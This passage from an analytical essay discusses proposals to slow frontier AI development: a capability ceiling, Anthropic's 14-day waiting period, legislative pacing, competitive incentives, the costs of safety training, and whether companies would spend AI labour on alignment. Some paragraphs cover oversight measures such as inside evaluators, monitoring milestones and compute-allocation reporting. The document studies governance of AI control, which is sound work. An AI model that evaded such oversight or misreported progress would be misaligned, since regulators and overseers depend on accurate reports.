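The company earns more without the ceiling, whatever its rival does. If neither accepts the ceiling, each earns 50. Accepting it alone costs the company 30, but if both accept it, the company loses only 5. A company that secretly broke a joint ceiling would gain 35, so it matters a great deal that developers can easily falsify their loss. The table leaves out the harm that an unsafe AI might do, because most of that harm would fall on other people.

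OpenAI has some experience of bearing the burden of a pause alone. Altman and Brockman write that in September 2026 the company paused the training and evaluation of its top models "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". They give no figure, and a company that wants its rivals to share a burden has a reason to emphasize it. Still, OpenAI had made a similar point about incentives before the pause. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, called the pressures of commercial and national competition "hard to escape" and wanted an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary.

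In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. He warned that commercial incentives can start a "race to the bottom". But he didn't want development to stop, partly because that could leave the technology to authoritarian governments and partly because of what AI could do for medicine. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can cure most major diseases within five to ten years, as Amodei believes, patients, who have no say in the negotiations, would be harmed along with companies by any delay a cap caused.

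Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on the same day as Altman and Brockman's essay, proposes principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the principles cover risk assessment, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Anthropic also took two steps on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026).

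Amodei's waiting period restricts what a company does with a model, whereas OpenAI's ceiling would restrict the model itself. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, writes that Amodei cares more about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman care more about how much smarter than people it gets. The waiting period is attractive for alignment research because Anthropic can still use its best model for safety work during those two weeks, with no loss of performance.

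A two-week wait is very short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hardly worth commenting on. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six 14-day waits would add up to at most 12 weeks, and probably less, because the previous model can continue capability research during each wait. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add up to 12 to 18 months. Amodei accepts that 14 days isn't long, but argues that the wait prevents the tightest loop, where a new model immediately starts improving its successor, and gives researchers some time to study the new model first.

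The difference between 14 days and 60 or more gives a rough idea of how much competition reduces a company's willingness to bear costs. Anthropic will bear a small cost alone and wants the law to impose a larger one on everyone. Investors did not seem alarmed by the small cost. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's price is weak evidence.

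A law in one country does not bind competitors in others. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) presents the views of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown would use up the lead before the work was finished. The group favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed, it would have the work resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Much of this dispute is about how long alignment will take, which depends on how much AI systems in the workable range could help.

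### What safety training has cost so far

Most of the evidence that AI can be made safer with little loss of performance comes from methods that do not cap a model's general ability. OpenAI trained a small InstructGPT model that people preferred to the much larger GPT-3. The training at first lowered the model's scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, but OpenAI recovered much of that loss by mixing in some ordinary pretraining. More recently, filtering out knowledge of biological weapons caused no measurable loss of performance, and the main drawback found in the repairs by Anthropic's automated researchers was a decline in following instructions.

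Researchers can infer little about the performance lost under a ceiling from the effects of filtering or of training a model to be helpful or honest. Such training changes what a model does with its abilities, and filtering removes one subject that most users never need, but a ceiling reduces ability in general. It avoids this loss only if it is higher than anything developers would have built, in which case it provides no protection. Researchers also can't measure the loss in the usual way, by testing a model with and without the restriction, because under an effective ceiling nobody builds the unrestricted model.

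If the cap is on pretraining loss, a small measured performance tax could even be a bad sign. The step from GPT-4o to o3 shows that developers can gain a lot of ability at a fixed loss by doing more reinforcement learning. If they responded to a cap that way, their models might score almost as well as unrestricted ones would have, and the tax would look small, but the scores would come from the kind of training that Kaplan warns about.

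A ceiling near the current level would let alignment researchers keep all the help they now get from models, which can run experiments and repair known faults. But they would give up the chance of a successor with better judgement about which questions matter and when an experiment has answered one. That could be a serious loss, since current agents are weakest at judgement. However, the ceiling would restrict pretraining but not later training, and nobody knows which of them will produce better judgement.

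### Whether companies would use the time

A slower pace helps alignment only if somebody does the research. The amount of AI labour that goes into it depends on the time available and the share that companies devote to it. If a company's annual AI labour stays constant, devoting 2% of it to alignment for four years provides as much labour as devoting 8% for one year. A company could therefore waste the whole benefit of a capability cap by using its models for other work.

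There are good reasons to fear that companies would use much of their AI systems' work and computing power for goals other than safety. Altman and Pachocki say that they need AI systems to work alongside them to make enough progress on alignment, and they expect such systems to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. But the automated researcher they describe is meant to accelerate research in general, and their other two main goals, speeding up the economy and giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI, would both need a great deal of the same computing power. Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI to accelerate safety research "nebulous".

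OpenAI's history supports the doubt. In 2023 it promised the team led by Leike and Sutskever a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year into a four-year plan, and Leike said as he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Part of Carlsmith's worry about a shortage of resources is that this will happen again with far more valuable machines.

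Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate their computing power, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee that work. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. Classifying work as safety research or product development would still take judgement, since a method that makes a model more obedient can count as either.

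Pachocki's plan might also improve the incentive. If companies couldn't build a more capable model until they reached a monitoring milestone, they would need alignment research to make better products, which would give them a commercial reason to fund it generously. They would have the same reason to claim they had already reached the milestone, so the people who judge that should not work for them.
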